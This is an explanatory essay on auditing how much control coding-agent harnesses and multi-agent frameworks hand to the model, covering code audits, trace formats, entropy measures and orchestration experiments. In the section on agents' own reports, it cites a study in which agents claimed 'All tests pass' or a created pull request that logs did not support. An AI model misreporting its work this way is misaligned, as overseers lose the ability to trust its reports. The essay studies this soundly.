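Cihon and colleagues published the earliest of the audits in February 2025. They examined ten applications that use AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations among several agents, choosing half for their popularity and half for their significance. Three raters read the code and scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, the orchestration of its agents, how often it consults a person, and how easily someone can observe what it is doing. The published scores are the raters' consensus.

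Orchestration is the attribute closest to the delegated share. The raters' main evidence for it was two AutoGen settings, one that caps the rounds in a group conversation and one that caps an agent's automatic replies.

| Orchestration | Setting in the code | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Predetermined | A limit of one, or never called | Composio, GraphRag_Ollama |
| Flexible but bounded | A limit above one | AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System, Dream Team, AutoTx, h2oGPT |
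| Unbounded | No limit set | Letta, Langflow, GPT-Academic |

Two applications score as predetermined, five as bounded and three as unbounded. These settings mainly determine when an exchange has to end, not who picks the next agent. Suppose a developer makes four agents speak in a fixed order and caps the conversation at 20 rounds. By the setting alone, this program would count as bounded rather than predetermined, although no model chooses the order. If the developer removed the cap, it would count as unbounded. The scores are therefore better evidence of the limits on a run than of the model's share of the decisions within it.

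The audit keeps the user's role separate from orchestration, and two applications show why this matters. Composio has predetermined orchestration but never consults the user. GPT-Academic has no limit on its exchanges, yet it is set to ask for human input at every step. Seven of the ten applications never consult the user, and these seven cover all three types of orchestration.

To measure how well the raters agreed, Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

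κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the raters use each level. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In a hypothetical example, three raters score ten applications. They all agree on seven, and one rater dissents on each of the other three. Each application has three pairs of raters, so 24 of the 30 pairs agree and P is 0.8. If the raters use the three levels 20%, 50% and 30% of the time, Pₑ is 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.68.

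The actual agreement for orchestration was 0.67, so the example shows roughly how much disagreement to expect even with a simple rule about one or two settings. Overall agreement was 0.64. It was 0.65 for consulting a person, 0.60 for the environment, 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions.

Cihon and colleagues explain that actions were hard to score because developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an application can do. The low kappa may also be partly due to eight of the ten applications scoring at the highest level for actions, since kappa falls when most scores are the same. If 24 of 30 pairs agree but 80% of the ratings are at one level and 20% at another, Pₑ is 0.68 and kappa is only about 0.38. An audit should therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa.

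Some of these applications are also platforms for building agents. Cihon and colleagues give AutoGen Studio and Composio as examples, and note that the agents users build can have very different degrees of autonomy. A score for the platform's code may therefore not apply to a particular agent built with it.

In October 2025, Microsoft introduced Agent Framework to replace AutoGen, which it put into maintenance mode. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework*, the company said AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches, but that it would not invest in new features. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April 2026 and urged AutoGen users to migrate. The new framework keeps AutoGen's patterns for coordinating agents, including group chat, and adds a stable engine for workflow graphs.

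Anyone repeating the audit on Agent Framework would have to work out again which settings matter. They would also need to record the workflow and the agents inside it separately, because a preview feature lets developers use Claude Code or GitHub Copilot as an agent in a workflow. The outer workflow could be completely predetermined while one of its steps runs a tool-calling loop of any length.

### Thirteen coding agents and one rater

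For an April 2026 audit of 13 open-source coding agents, Rombaut traced each agent's main loop at a pinned commit to find out what controls the loop, rather than looking up particular settings.

| What drives the loop | Agents | Decisions that the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Aider | Code sends failed tests back to the model without asking the user |
| The harness | Agentless, AutoCodeRover | AutoCodeRover's model chooses its own searches, for up to 15 rounds |
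| The model | SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode, Moatless Tools, DARS-Agent, and Prometheus as a hybrid | In Prometheus, code controls the moves between stages |

The user drives one agent, the harness drives two, and the model drives ten if Prometheus, a hybrid, is counted as model-driven.

Rombaut alone made all of these classifications, using AI coding assistants to help navigate the code. Rombaut checked the assistants' observations against the source and later rechecked 296 claims. Of these, 267 were correct, 19 needed correcting (mostly line numbers), and 10 were simplifications that Rombaut considered minor. This suggests the factual claims are mostly reliable, but it doesn't show whether another person would have put the agents in the same groups.

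Raters should compare their answers for each agent as well as their totals, because the totals could match even when the raters disagree. For example, a second rater might decide that the model drives AutoCodeRover's loop, since it chooses the searches, and that the harness drives Prometheus, since code controls the stages. The count would still be one, two and ten, although the raters had disagreed about two of the 13 agents.

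The 11 agents that combine several control structures draw on five kinds, according to Rombaut:

- a ReAct loop
- a repair loop, which tests the model's code and returns any errors
- planning first and then carrying out the plan
- making several complete attempts
- tree search, which explores alternative sequences of actions from the same starting point

Agentless and mini-SWE-agent come closest to using just one.

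In these combinations, code and the model make some decisions jointly. In Moatless Tools, a scoring step rates each partial attempt from −100 to 100, and code uses the scores and a count of how often it has tried each path to choose which attempt to extend. If a model supplies the scores, that choice is mixed. DARS-Agent also searches a tree, but a model compares several possible actions and picks one, so the decision is the model's. In Agentless, the model generates 20 candidate fixes by default, and code selects the most common one. Rombaut classes Moatless Tools and DARS-Agent as driven by the model because the model selects the tools in both, but this label doesn't indicate who chooses between attempts.

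The number of options the model has at each decision also varies within this group. Prometheus gives its model five file tools at the editing step and one tool, for running commands, when it verifies a fix. Codex's harness rebuilds the tool list before every model call because external tools can appear or disappear during a session. An auditor can find the code that builds this list but can't tell from the source how many tools it will contain on a given turn.

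### Eleven harnesses, eight of them twice

In July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues published their audit of eleven harnesses, including the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. They had examined eight of the eleven for an April edition, so they could also compare those eight across the two dates.

None of the eleven harnesses imports a general agent framework such as LangGraph, AutoGen or CrewAI to run its agents. Barbaste and colleagues checked each harness's dependency lists and searched about four million lines of code for imports. The closest exceptions were OpenCode, which uses an outside library to communicate with models, and Aider, which has an optional framework component for searching its own help pages. The search could have missed a framework that a harness loads indirectly, but it is unlikely to have missed one in all eleven.

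This limits what anyone can learn about these products from framework documentation. Each product has its own loop and its own names for limits and exits, so an auditor can't look up the same two settings in all of them, the way Cihon and colleagues could in AutoGen applications. The finding doesn't extend to all coding agents, though, since Prometheus, which is in Rombaut's sample, runs on LangGraph.

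The same branch can have a different selector in each of these hand-written loops. A good example is what happens when an agent seems to be stuck:

| Harness | Sign of trouble | What happens | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Three identical tool calls in a row | The harness asks the user whether to allow it | The user |
| Gemini CLI | Five identical tool calls | The harness stops the loop | Code |
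| Gemini CLI | More than 30 turns on one request | A model checks periodically for a loop | A model |
| Hermes | Two identical failures | The harness adds a warning to the result | The main model |
| Claude Code, Codex, Pi | No automatic check | The run continues | The main model |

Hermes also has code that would stop the run after eight identical failures, but it is off by default. An auditor who skipped step 4 would attribute a decision to the code that the model normally makes.

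Hermes can also keep the model from ending its turn. If the model gives a final answer after changing code files and hasn't checked them since, the harness starts another round of work. The model still chooses how to check the files, but it doesn't fully control when to stop.

#### Claude Code and Codex

Barbaste and colleagues contrast how Claude Code and Codex organise work. In Claude Code's coordinator mode, a lead agent takes its workers through research, synthesis, implementation and verification. Codex relied mainly on operating system restrictions for safety and left the model to organise the work.

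Claude Code is described as enforcing its four phases, but in the same account the lead agent combines the workers' findings and delegates the next phase. The phases therefore look like a developer's plan that the model carries out, which is a weaker constraint than an order fixed in code. The restriction on the workers is firmer, since they can use only the 16 tools on a list in the harness. The four phases don't describe every Claude Code session, because someone has to switch on the coordinator mode.

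By July the gap had narrowed. Codex had a planning mode that users could select, defined roles for subagents, and a record of how deeply agents were nested. It also had Guardian, a separate model session that reviews risky actions. Most of these are structures that OpenAI's developers wrote, although Guardian's verdicts come from a model.

The newest Claude Code source that Barbaste and colleagues had was a snapshot from March 2026, so they could see Codex becoming more like that snapshot but not what Anthropic changed afterwards. For example, Anthropic released dynamic workflows in late May, so an audit of the current version might find that Claude Code now leaves more of the coordination to the model than it did in March.

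#### More structure and more delegation

The two editions show developers adding rules and limits of their own while also giving models new choices.

| Harness | What developers added or tightened | What the model gained |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A planning mode, roles for subagents, tracking of nested agents | Delegating without a request at the highest reasoning setting, and starting one subagent per row of a file |
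| OpenHands | Role files that set each subagent's tools and permissions | Running several delegated tasks at once, where the old version ran one at a time |
| Mistral Vibe | A planning mode in which the model can write only to the plan file | Deciding whether to commit its changes, which its old prompt prohibited |
| Mini-SWE-agent | A time limit, and a cap on badly formatted replies in a row | Nothing comparable |

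Planning modes that block edits spread from two of the four model companies' harnesses to all four over the same period. Some of the new structure also gives decisions to another model. One OpenHands feature sends each finished run to a judge model, which either ends the work or writes a new instruction for the agent. Developers wrote the outer loop, but the main model and the judge make the decisions in it.

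The delegated share can fall even when the model makes more decisions. Suppose the model makes eight of ten branching decisions in one version of a harness. In the next version it makes twelve, and the developers' code makes four instead of two. The model makes 50% more decisions, but its share falls from 80% to 75%. An audit that compares versions should report both counts as well as the share.

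The change in Mistral Vibe came from deleting a prompt rule that told the model never to commit, or save changes to a project's permanent history. OpenAI dropped a similar rule from Codex's newest prompts and used configuration switches instead. If the harness enforces such a switch, the executor changes from the model to code. Deleting the rule without a replacement leaves the decision to the model. An auditor who compared only the prompts would see the same edit in both products.

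Some apparent changes between audits may be corrections to the earlier audit. Barbaste and colleagues count Guardian among the features that spread between their two editions. Rombaut's audit already describes Guardian in April, so OpenAI may have added it shortly after the first snapshot, or Barbaste and colleagues may have missed it on their first reading. They acknowledge one such error in their April edition, which named the wrong language for Codex's permission rules. The rules had not changed. Before reporting a feature as new, an auditor should search the older version for it.

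### Frequency, size and closed code

An auditor reading source code can list the possible branches but can't tell how often runs reach them. For example, a harness might have five branch points. At one, the model picks the next action or stops. At the other four, code checks for a turn limit, repeated calls, failed calls to retry, and a conversation that is too long. Counting branch points gives the model 20% of the decisions. But if a run has 40 turns and none of the four checks changes anything, the model has chosen every step. The 20% describes only the program's design.

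Rombaut has the same reservation about features that depend on configuration. SWE-agent has 35 tools in its source but loads three by default. You can't tell from the source alone how many people load the rest.

Growth in a harness's code, like its size, is a poor guide to the model's authority. New code could restrict the model, give it another tool or change a menu. Codex grew from about 621,000 lines to 1.12 million between the two editions of Barbaste and colleagues' audit, and the additions included plugins and a voice feature. About three-fifths of OpenCode's code, excluding tests, is for user interfaces and connecting other software. Barbaste and colleagues also warn that their line counts are approximate and depend on the counting method.

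The largest gap is in closed products. Rombaut excluded five of 22 candidates, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot Workspace, because their source code was unavailable. Barbaste and colleagues included Claude Code only by using source code that had circulated publicly without an official release, and they call this the hardest part of their study to reproduce. Of the 15 significant harnesses they list outside their sample, seven are closed. The gap may grow, since Google has announced a closed successor to the open-source Gemini CLI.

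For a closed product, an auditor can combine the documentation with tests from outside. If the vendor documents a turn limit, the auditor can set it to three, give the agent a task that needs ten turns, and check whether it stops after three. Such tests can't reveal a branch that the vendor never documented, so the audit's list of branches may be incomplete.

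## Recording traces and calculating who decided

A trace can show how often runs reach each branch and which way they go, which an audit of source code leaves out. But many traces only list what happened. For example, a refund agent's trace might contain the same line, "issue_refund, $140", whether a rule in the code triggered the payment, the model chose it or a manager approved it. Attributing the decision requires more information, which the harness has to save during the run.

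### What to record at each branch

A usable record for one branch of the refund task could look like this:

```
run, branch:       417, 3
state:             order found, policy not yet checked
options:           check_policy, ask_customer, issue_refund, close_case
proposed:          ask_customer
executed:          ask_customer
author, executor:  model, model
prompt version:    12 (no rule for this branch)
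checks:            turn limit (passed)
approval:          none required
parent:            main session
script:            none
```

The trace has to record the options available at the moment of the decision, because a harness can change the tool list between model calls. *Brain API* (2026) tests how much recording them helps by trying to answer six questions an auditor might later ask about a decision, using only the record. An ordinary log of what a checker admitted or rejected was enough to answer two of the questions, while a record that kept the alternatives was enough to answer all six. The score means little, because the same people wrote the questions and designed the record that scored higher. But the reasoning behind it is sound, since a checker that receives only one proposed action has no alternatives to record.

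The proposed action and the executed action need separate entries because a hook can rewrite a call. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a format that stores the model's proposal, each guardrail's verdict on it, and the outcome separately. For approvals, the format records the approver's identity and the prompt the approver saw. For subagents, it records the requesting agent's identity, a link to the matching event in that agent's log, and the scope of the authority it delegated.

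The "author" entry depends on the prompt version, because without the prompt an auditor can't tell whether the model followed a developer's rule or made its own choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a dispute over whether an insurer's AI assistant said that some damage was covered. The operational data shows that the request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens, but not which version of the system prompt was in force or whether a person reviewed the answer.

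A trace can easily miss checks that let an action through. Suppose a harness tests for a turn limit and for repeated calls before each of 40 turns, and neither test ever stops the run. If the trace records checks only when they block something, it contains 40 choices by the model and none by the code, so the delegated share is 100%. Counting the 80 passed checks lowers the share to 40/120, or 33%. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes an audit record that would avoid this problem because it holds the result of every rule for each call, along with the policy version. It is best to keep the passed checks in their own column and report the share both with and without them.

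If the model writes code, the record also needs the full text of each script that ran.

Some selectors will remain unknown, especially in old traces. It's better to report a range than to guess. If the model made 60 of 100 decisions, code made 25, and the trace doesn't show who made the other 15, the delegated share is between 60% and 75%.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. It represents each operation as a "span", with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that contains it. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for a span's details, so traces from different frameworks are comparable.

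The conventions are still in development. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. The comparison below uses OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of fields that remains at the old location. According to Wang, the newer draft adds a "plan" operation, and it may also contain fields that the old list lacks.

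| What attribution requires | What OpenTelemetry's list offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The definitions of the available tools | Options that aren't tools, such as stopping or taking a path in a graph |
| Selector | Nothing | Any field for who selected |
| Rule or prompt in force | System instructions, the prompt's name, the agent's version | Rules in the developer's code |
| Vetoes and approvals | Nothing | The verdict, the rule and the approver |
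| Link from parent to subagent | Agent identifiers and nested spans | Who wrote the subagent's instructions |
| Saved scripts | A tool call's arguments, which may include a script | A field for scripts and their versions |
| What ended the run | The reason the model stopped writing | Whether a limit in the code ended the run |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for tool definitions and system instructions, but they are "opt-in", so a trace with default settings can lack both the tools the model could choose from and its prompt. There are good reasons for this default, since tool lists can be long and prompts may contain personal data.

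Span names also don't show what selected the next step. The conventions have one operation for invoking an agent and another for invoking a workflow. Some frameworks, including Google's ADK, have workflow agents that coordinate other agents. They record these as agent invocations, and under the conventions they should not use the workflow operation. An ADK template that runs three steps in a fixed order can therefore appear in a trace as an agent, even though code sets the order.

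TinyFish similarly complains that the conventions record which software ran but not who authorized it to act. Developers can add their own fields for approvals and selectors, but different companies will probably choose different names. Comparing traces from different dates also takes care. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, and software built for 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old fields by default.

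### What researchers have extracted from traces

Published trace studies mostly reconstruct what agents did, and they differ in how much they reveal about who decided it.

#### Decision pathways of repair agents

Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, traced five bug-fixing agents across 500 tasks. A language model briefly summarized each step, and human reviewers corrected the summaries. The team then merged similar steps into the nodes of a single graph. For example, one agent's browser search and another's call to an internal search tool became the same node. The team checked every node against the agents' source code and documentation.

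The graph shows that all five agents gather context, write a patch and test it, but in different ways. MASAI writes tests early, while SWE-agent and OpenHands write them after the patch. The number on each connection is how many of the five agents took that path. A path that an agent took once looks the same as one it took on every task, so the graph doesn't include the frequencies needed to calculate a delegated share.

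Ceka and colleagues separately divide the agents into "workflow-based" ones, which follow a fixed pipeline, and "open-process" ones, in which the model controls execution. The graph uses the same arrows for both, so an arrow from patching to testing might represent an order the developer fixed in one agent and a choice the model made in another.

In a sample trace from AutoCodeRover, the message that lists the available search functions has the role "user", although the harness wrote it. Ceka and colleagues correctly treat this role as a label for prompts and feedback. Anyone who took "user" to mean a person would wrongly attribute many decisions to people.

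#### Options that an agent set aside

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for reviewing long research runs. The system draws a run as a tree of directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with a rationale for each. In the opening example, an agent works overnight on why step-by-step prompting helps on some tests and not on others. It runs 46 experiments, narrows six families of models to two, and adopts a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. Narrowing the models and adopting the threshold both affect the findings, and a reader would have to search hours of transcript to find these choices.

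Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and engineers, all of whom had trouble recovering what their agents had decided and why. Another 14 then reviewed runs with Atlas and with a standard chat workspace, and reported that decisions were clearer in Atlas. Both workspaces gave participants the complete transcript, so the difference came from how it was presented. Participants' ratings don't establish that Atlas's tree contained every important decision.

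Records like this come closest to the "options" entry in the refund example, but an agent may consider fewer options than it has. For example, a model that considers two tools and ignores ten others still had 12 to choose from.

#### Agents' own reports

An agent's closing summary is a poor source for attributing decisions, though it is the most convenient record of a run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared summaries with logs in 5,851 coding sessions, most of them from Claude Code, and found that a summary referred to an average of 9.4% of its session's logged actions.

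That figure is less damning than it sounds, because it mainly reflects how short the summaries are. The study matches each claim in a summary to at most one action, and the median session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims. Even a completely honest summary with four claims can cover no more than 7% of 59 actions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the log with the plan that the agent stated beforehand:

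divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the sequence of planned steps, L is the log, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both in the same order. If an agent plans to read, write and test but actually reads, tests and writes, the longest shared sequence has two steps and the divergence is 1/3. The median divergence across the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan was also 1/3.

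The more a run diverged from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because if every planned step appears in the log in order, anything the summary shares with the plan is also in the log, so the summary can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The correlation therefore overstates how strongly summaries drift toward abandoned plans.

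One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched test files, and another said it had created a pull request when, according to its log, it had only inspected existing work. An auditor who relied on these summaries would credit the model with actions it never took.

The study also suggests caution in using a language model to label traces. Of the 99 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model to judge, the model labeled 67% as supported by the log, while a human coder labeled 36% as supported. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.185, and they drew no conclusions from those labels.

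#### Process mining

Process mining reconstructs a flow chart from a log of events. Companies use it to study how they handle orders and invoices, and several research groups now apply it to agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts the work by aim into detecting anomalies, diagnosing failures, assessing execution and assessing trustworthiness. None of these categories covers who selected each step, but the same methods can help find the steps where that question is worth asking.

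*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 371 runs of four agents that take orders, manage stock, make drinks and handle refunds for an imaginary coffee shop. The chart mined from these runs shows that the order agent passed work to the inventory agent 191 times and to the customer service agent 66 times. Comparing the runs with the intended process showed that the order agent sometimes skipped calculating the total. Among similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in four.

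The runs came from a workshop where the organizers deliberately induced some of the failures, so the frequencies are weak evidence about agents in real use. The log also limits attribution because it has event types for a user's prompt, the start and finish of an agent, a model call, a tool call and a handoff between agents, but none for a branch in ordinary code. Anyone who calculated a delegated share from it would find almost no decisions by the developer's code, even if the code had made many.

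*Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) suggests a way around this. Process mining finds the points where runs split, and a language model then reads the agent's specification to help explain the variation. The same approach would work for attribution. The trace gives the splits and their frequencies, and someone then checks the source code to see what selects the path at each split.

### The entropy of the next action

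Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For the next action, A, in a given state, s, it is:

H(A | s) = −Σ p(a | s) log₂ p(a | s)

Here p(a | s) is the share of runs in state s that continue with action a, and the sum covers all the actions that occur. A choice that splits evenly between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always selects the same action has an entropy of 0 bits.

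Suppose the refund loop runs 100 times. After the order lookup, 80 runs go to a policy check and 20 go to a question for the customer:

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

If the developer had fixed the policy check as the next step, all 100 runs would take it and the entropy would be 0.

If the state includes the entire conversation so far, almost every state occurs only once, and a state with only one run always has an entropy of 0. If it includes too little, runs at quite different stages are grouped together. For this branch, "order found, policy not yet checked" is about the right level of detail. The state should also include the tool list and the prompt version, because both affect the model's choice.

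A different measure with a similar name leaves out the state. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) defines "action entropy" over all the actions in a set of runs, regardless of what came before them. In one test with artificial traces, an agent that always took the same two steps in the same order scored 1 bit, because each step made up half of its actions. Its "trajectory entropy", calculated over complete sequences of steps, was 0.

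Agents running on real models can also have high action entropy while following a fixed order. Arigbabu used both LangChain and Google's ADK to build an agent that plans a course of study, and ran each version on three requests. Both versions had an action entropy of 2.32 bits, which is log₂ 5, the value for five different steps that occur equally often, yet the sequence of steps never changed. The two values matched partly because Arigbabu recorded both versions with the same five-step format, and the paper points out that the match is no evidence that they behave identically. Only the entropy given the state, or the trajectory entropy, would reveal the fixed order.

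### Variation between inputs and between reruns

The 0.72 bits could come from differences between customers or from chance. To find out, the shop can take ten emails and run each one ten times with the same model and harness. All three of these results add up to 80 policy checks and 20 questions:

| What happens with the ten emails | Total entropy | Between inputs | Between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
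| Eight emails always lead to a policy check, two always lead to a question | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Every email leads to a policy check eight times and a question twice | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Six emails always lead to a policy check, four lead to each action five times | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The split comes from a standard identity:

H(A | s) = H(A | s, X) + I(A; X | s)

X is the input, here the email. The first term on the right is the entropy of the action across reruns of the same email, averaged over all emails. The second, the mutual information, is how much knowing the email reduces uncertainty about the action. In the last row, six emails have a rerun entropy of 0 and four have 1 bit, for an average of 0.40 bits. The remaining 0.32 bits come from differences between emails.

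In the first row, the agent responds consistently to something in the emails, perhaps a missing photo of a damaged product. In the second, customers with identical problems may get different treatment for no reason found in the emails. A shop would probably want to fix only the second case.

The variation across Vu and colleagues' coffee orders can't be divided in this way. The 13-to-four split has an entropy of 0.79 bits, but the orders were similar, not identical, so the barista agent may have reacted to a difference in wording or varied by chance.

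Too few reruns make the model look more consistent than it is. If an email leads to a policy check 80% of the time, five reruns will all go the same way about one time in three, and ten will do so about one time in nine. Small samples also cause some of the chance variation to be counted in the column for inputs.

Tools can add variation too. If the order database changes between reruns, the model may act differently because it read something different. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two sources over a whole run:

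H(a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T | s₀) = Σₜ [H(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) + H(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)]

Here s₀ is the starting state, aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is the result the tool returns, and hₜ₋₁ is everything that happened before step t. The first term inside the brackets is the uncertainty in the agent's actions, and the second is the uncertainty in the tools' results. Supplying recorded results during reruns sets the second term to 0, as long as every call the agent makes has a recorded result.

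### How the numbers mislead

Entropy measures how much the choices vary, not whether the model had the authority to make them. Suppose the model is free to choose among four tools after the order lookup and picks the policy check in all 100 runs. The entropy is 0, as it would be if the developer had fixed the step. The difference appears only when circumstances change, such as when the shop deletes the policy tool or a customer sends a strange request. The model may then do something different, while the fixed program will attempt the same step.

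It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit the model with a decision that code made. Suppose ordinary code asks the customer a question whenever an order has no photo attached, and two in ten orders have none. The next step then has an entropy of 0.72 bits, even though the model selects nothing.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that an agent can be confidently wrong at a low-entropy step, and that a high-entropy step can be harmless if several actions would work equally well.

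All of these measures depend on how finely the trace is divided into steps. In the refund loop, the model makes four of the five branching decisions, or 80%. If the harness records the policy check as three tool calls (open the policy, find the section on returns, read the exceptions), the model gains two decisions and its share rises to 6/7, or 86%, even though it has no more authority than before. Similarly, if half of the 20 questions ask for a photo and half ask for a reason, counting them as different actions raises the entropy from 0.72 to 0.92 bits.

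Researchers cut steps in very different ways:

- *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) reduces bug-fixing runs to sequences of three phases: finding the bug, patching it and validating the patch.
- *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) groups replies by what they do, so three wordings of a request for confirmation count as one activity.
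- *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) groups model calls that share a system prompt, which could put every turn of a simple tool-calling loop into one node.

Each choice suits its purpose, but results based on different groupings aren't comparable. One safeguard is to fix the list of branches before looking at the traces, then recalculate the results with a finer and a coarser list. If a comparison between two agents reverses with either list, the traces don't support it.

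Long runs can also dominate the totals. Suppose nine runs have ten decisions each and the model makes two in each, while a tenth run gets stuck in a loop and has 110 decisions, of which the model makes 99. Pooling the decisions gives a delegated share of 117/200, or 59%, while averaging the ten runs' shares gives 27%. A report should include both, because the pooled figure describes the typical decision and the average describes the typical run. Averaging entropy over states has the same problem, because one run that passes through "payment failed" 50 times gives that state a large weight.

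Traces cover only the branches that runs reached. If every refund in a month was below $100, that month's traces will contain no decisions about a manager's approval, however important that branch is. The list of branches should therefore come from the source code where possible.

### Three figures for each branch

The delegated share, the entropy and the variation between reruns correct for one another's weaknesses. The table shows all three for the step after the order lookup, using the ten emails and ten reruns.

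| What selects the next step | Delegated share | Entropy | Between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code always checks the policy | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Code asks a question if the photo is missing | 0% | 0.72 | 0 |
| The model always checks the policy | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| The model always asks a question for the same two emails | 100% | 0.72 | 0 |
| The model asks a question in two of every ten reruns | 100% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

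Entropy and rerun variation can't distinguish the first row from the third, or the second from the fourth. Only the delegated share can, and calculating it requires knowing the selector from the code or a field in the trace. But the delegated share is the same for the last three rows, which describe very different agents.

Of the last three agents, the one in the third row would be the easiest for the shop to convert into a fixed pipeline. The model has behaved like a fixed step for 100 runs, so a developer could write that step into the code and expect few differences on similar emails. For the agent in the fourth row, the developer would have to work out which feature of the emails the model responds to. For the one in the fifth row, the developer would first have to decide what the right action is.

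Anyone publishing these figures should include the list of branches, the definition of each state, the number of inputs and reruns, and the share of decisions with an unknown selector. Reruns are expensive because each one repeats the model calls. A team with a small budget could restart from a saved state just before one branch instead of repeating whole runs, and begin with the branches where a mistake would do the most harm.

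## Testing whether the model's choices change the result

A framework can leave a choice to the model that doesn't affect the result. If the refund agent can choose whether to read the order or the policy first, that choice counts toward the delegated share, but the customer gets the same refund either way. A delegated share of 80% could consist mostly of choices like this.

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a point in a run "routine" if every action the model might take there leads to the same distribution of final results, and "critical" otherwise. For a coding agent, deciding whether a bug is in the parser or the optimizer is critical. Once the agent has decided to look at the failing tests, it hardly matters whether it runs all the tests, runs one of them or reads a saved log. Their "decision density" is the share of turns that are critical:

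ρ = C / T

C is the average number of critical turns in a run, and T is the total number of turns. If the model makes all 40 choices in a run and four are critical, the delegated share is 100% and the decision density is 10%.

Pernot and Retault developed the measure to study how agents learn, and tested it in an artificial environment where they set the density themselves, so they give no figure for real agents. The definition also covers only actions the model might take. If the model always checks the refund policy, that step counts as routine, even if skipping it would make the run fail.

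Finding the critical choices takes an experiment that changes a choice, or who makes it, and compares the results. Researchers have done this at three scales:

| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a decision | Code makes a decision that the model used to make | The model, tools, prompts and tasks |
| Harness swap | All the software around the model | The model and tasks |
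| Replay | One action in one recorded run | Everything before that action |

### Moving decisions from the model to code

In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, published in May 2026, Lwin and Kumar varied whether code or the model controlled the workflow. They had three models translate a standard suite of COBOL programs into Python. Under fixed control, code applied the edits, validated them and ran the tests in a set order, with set rules for retries. Under model control, the model chose the tools and their order, and decided when to retry and when to stop. Both versions used the same prompts, tools and source programs.

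| Model | Who controls the steps | Mean accuracy | Success rate | Accuracy at the 5th percentile | Mean accuracy in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
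| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Code | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the translation gives the same output as the original program. A run succeeds only if the translation runs without errors and passes every test. With all three models, fixed control had slightly higher accuracy and its worst runs were better, while model control had a higher success rate.

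These results are compatible. Suppose each arrangement produces ten translations and each translation faces 100 tests. Fixed control produces eight perfect translations and two that fail five tests each, for an accuracy of 99% and a success rate of 80%. Model control produces nine perfect translations and one that fails 20 tests, for an accuracy of 98% and a success rate of 90%. A company that checks every translation might prefer model control, because it would have one translation to repair instead of two.

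I would not build much on the accuracy figures, though.

The differences in mean accuracy are half a point or less, and the results don't include margins of error. Translations from the two arrangements passed 9,006 and 8,986 of the suite's tests, while the original COBOL passed only 8,886, so the tests are an imperfect check on whether a translation behaves like the original.

The difference in token use and cost is much larger. For complex groups of programs, model control often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, compared with roughly 400,000 to 700,000 under fixed control. Overall, model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. For programs that read and write files in sequence, a successful translation cost over $140 under model control and about $40 under fixed control.

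Lwin and Kumar changed tool choice, order, retries and stopping together, so the extra tokens could have come from needless retries, late stopping or something else. Testing every combination of the four would take 2⁴ = 16 versions of the system. A smaller test would use five versions, one in which the model makes all four decisions and four that each take a different decision away from the model. It would miss interactions, such as a retry limit that matters only when the model also decides when to stop.

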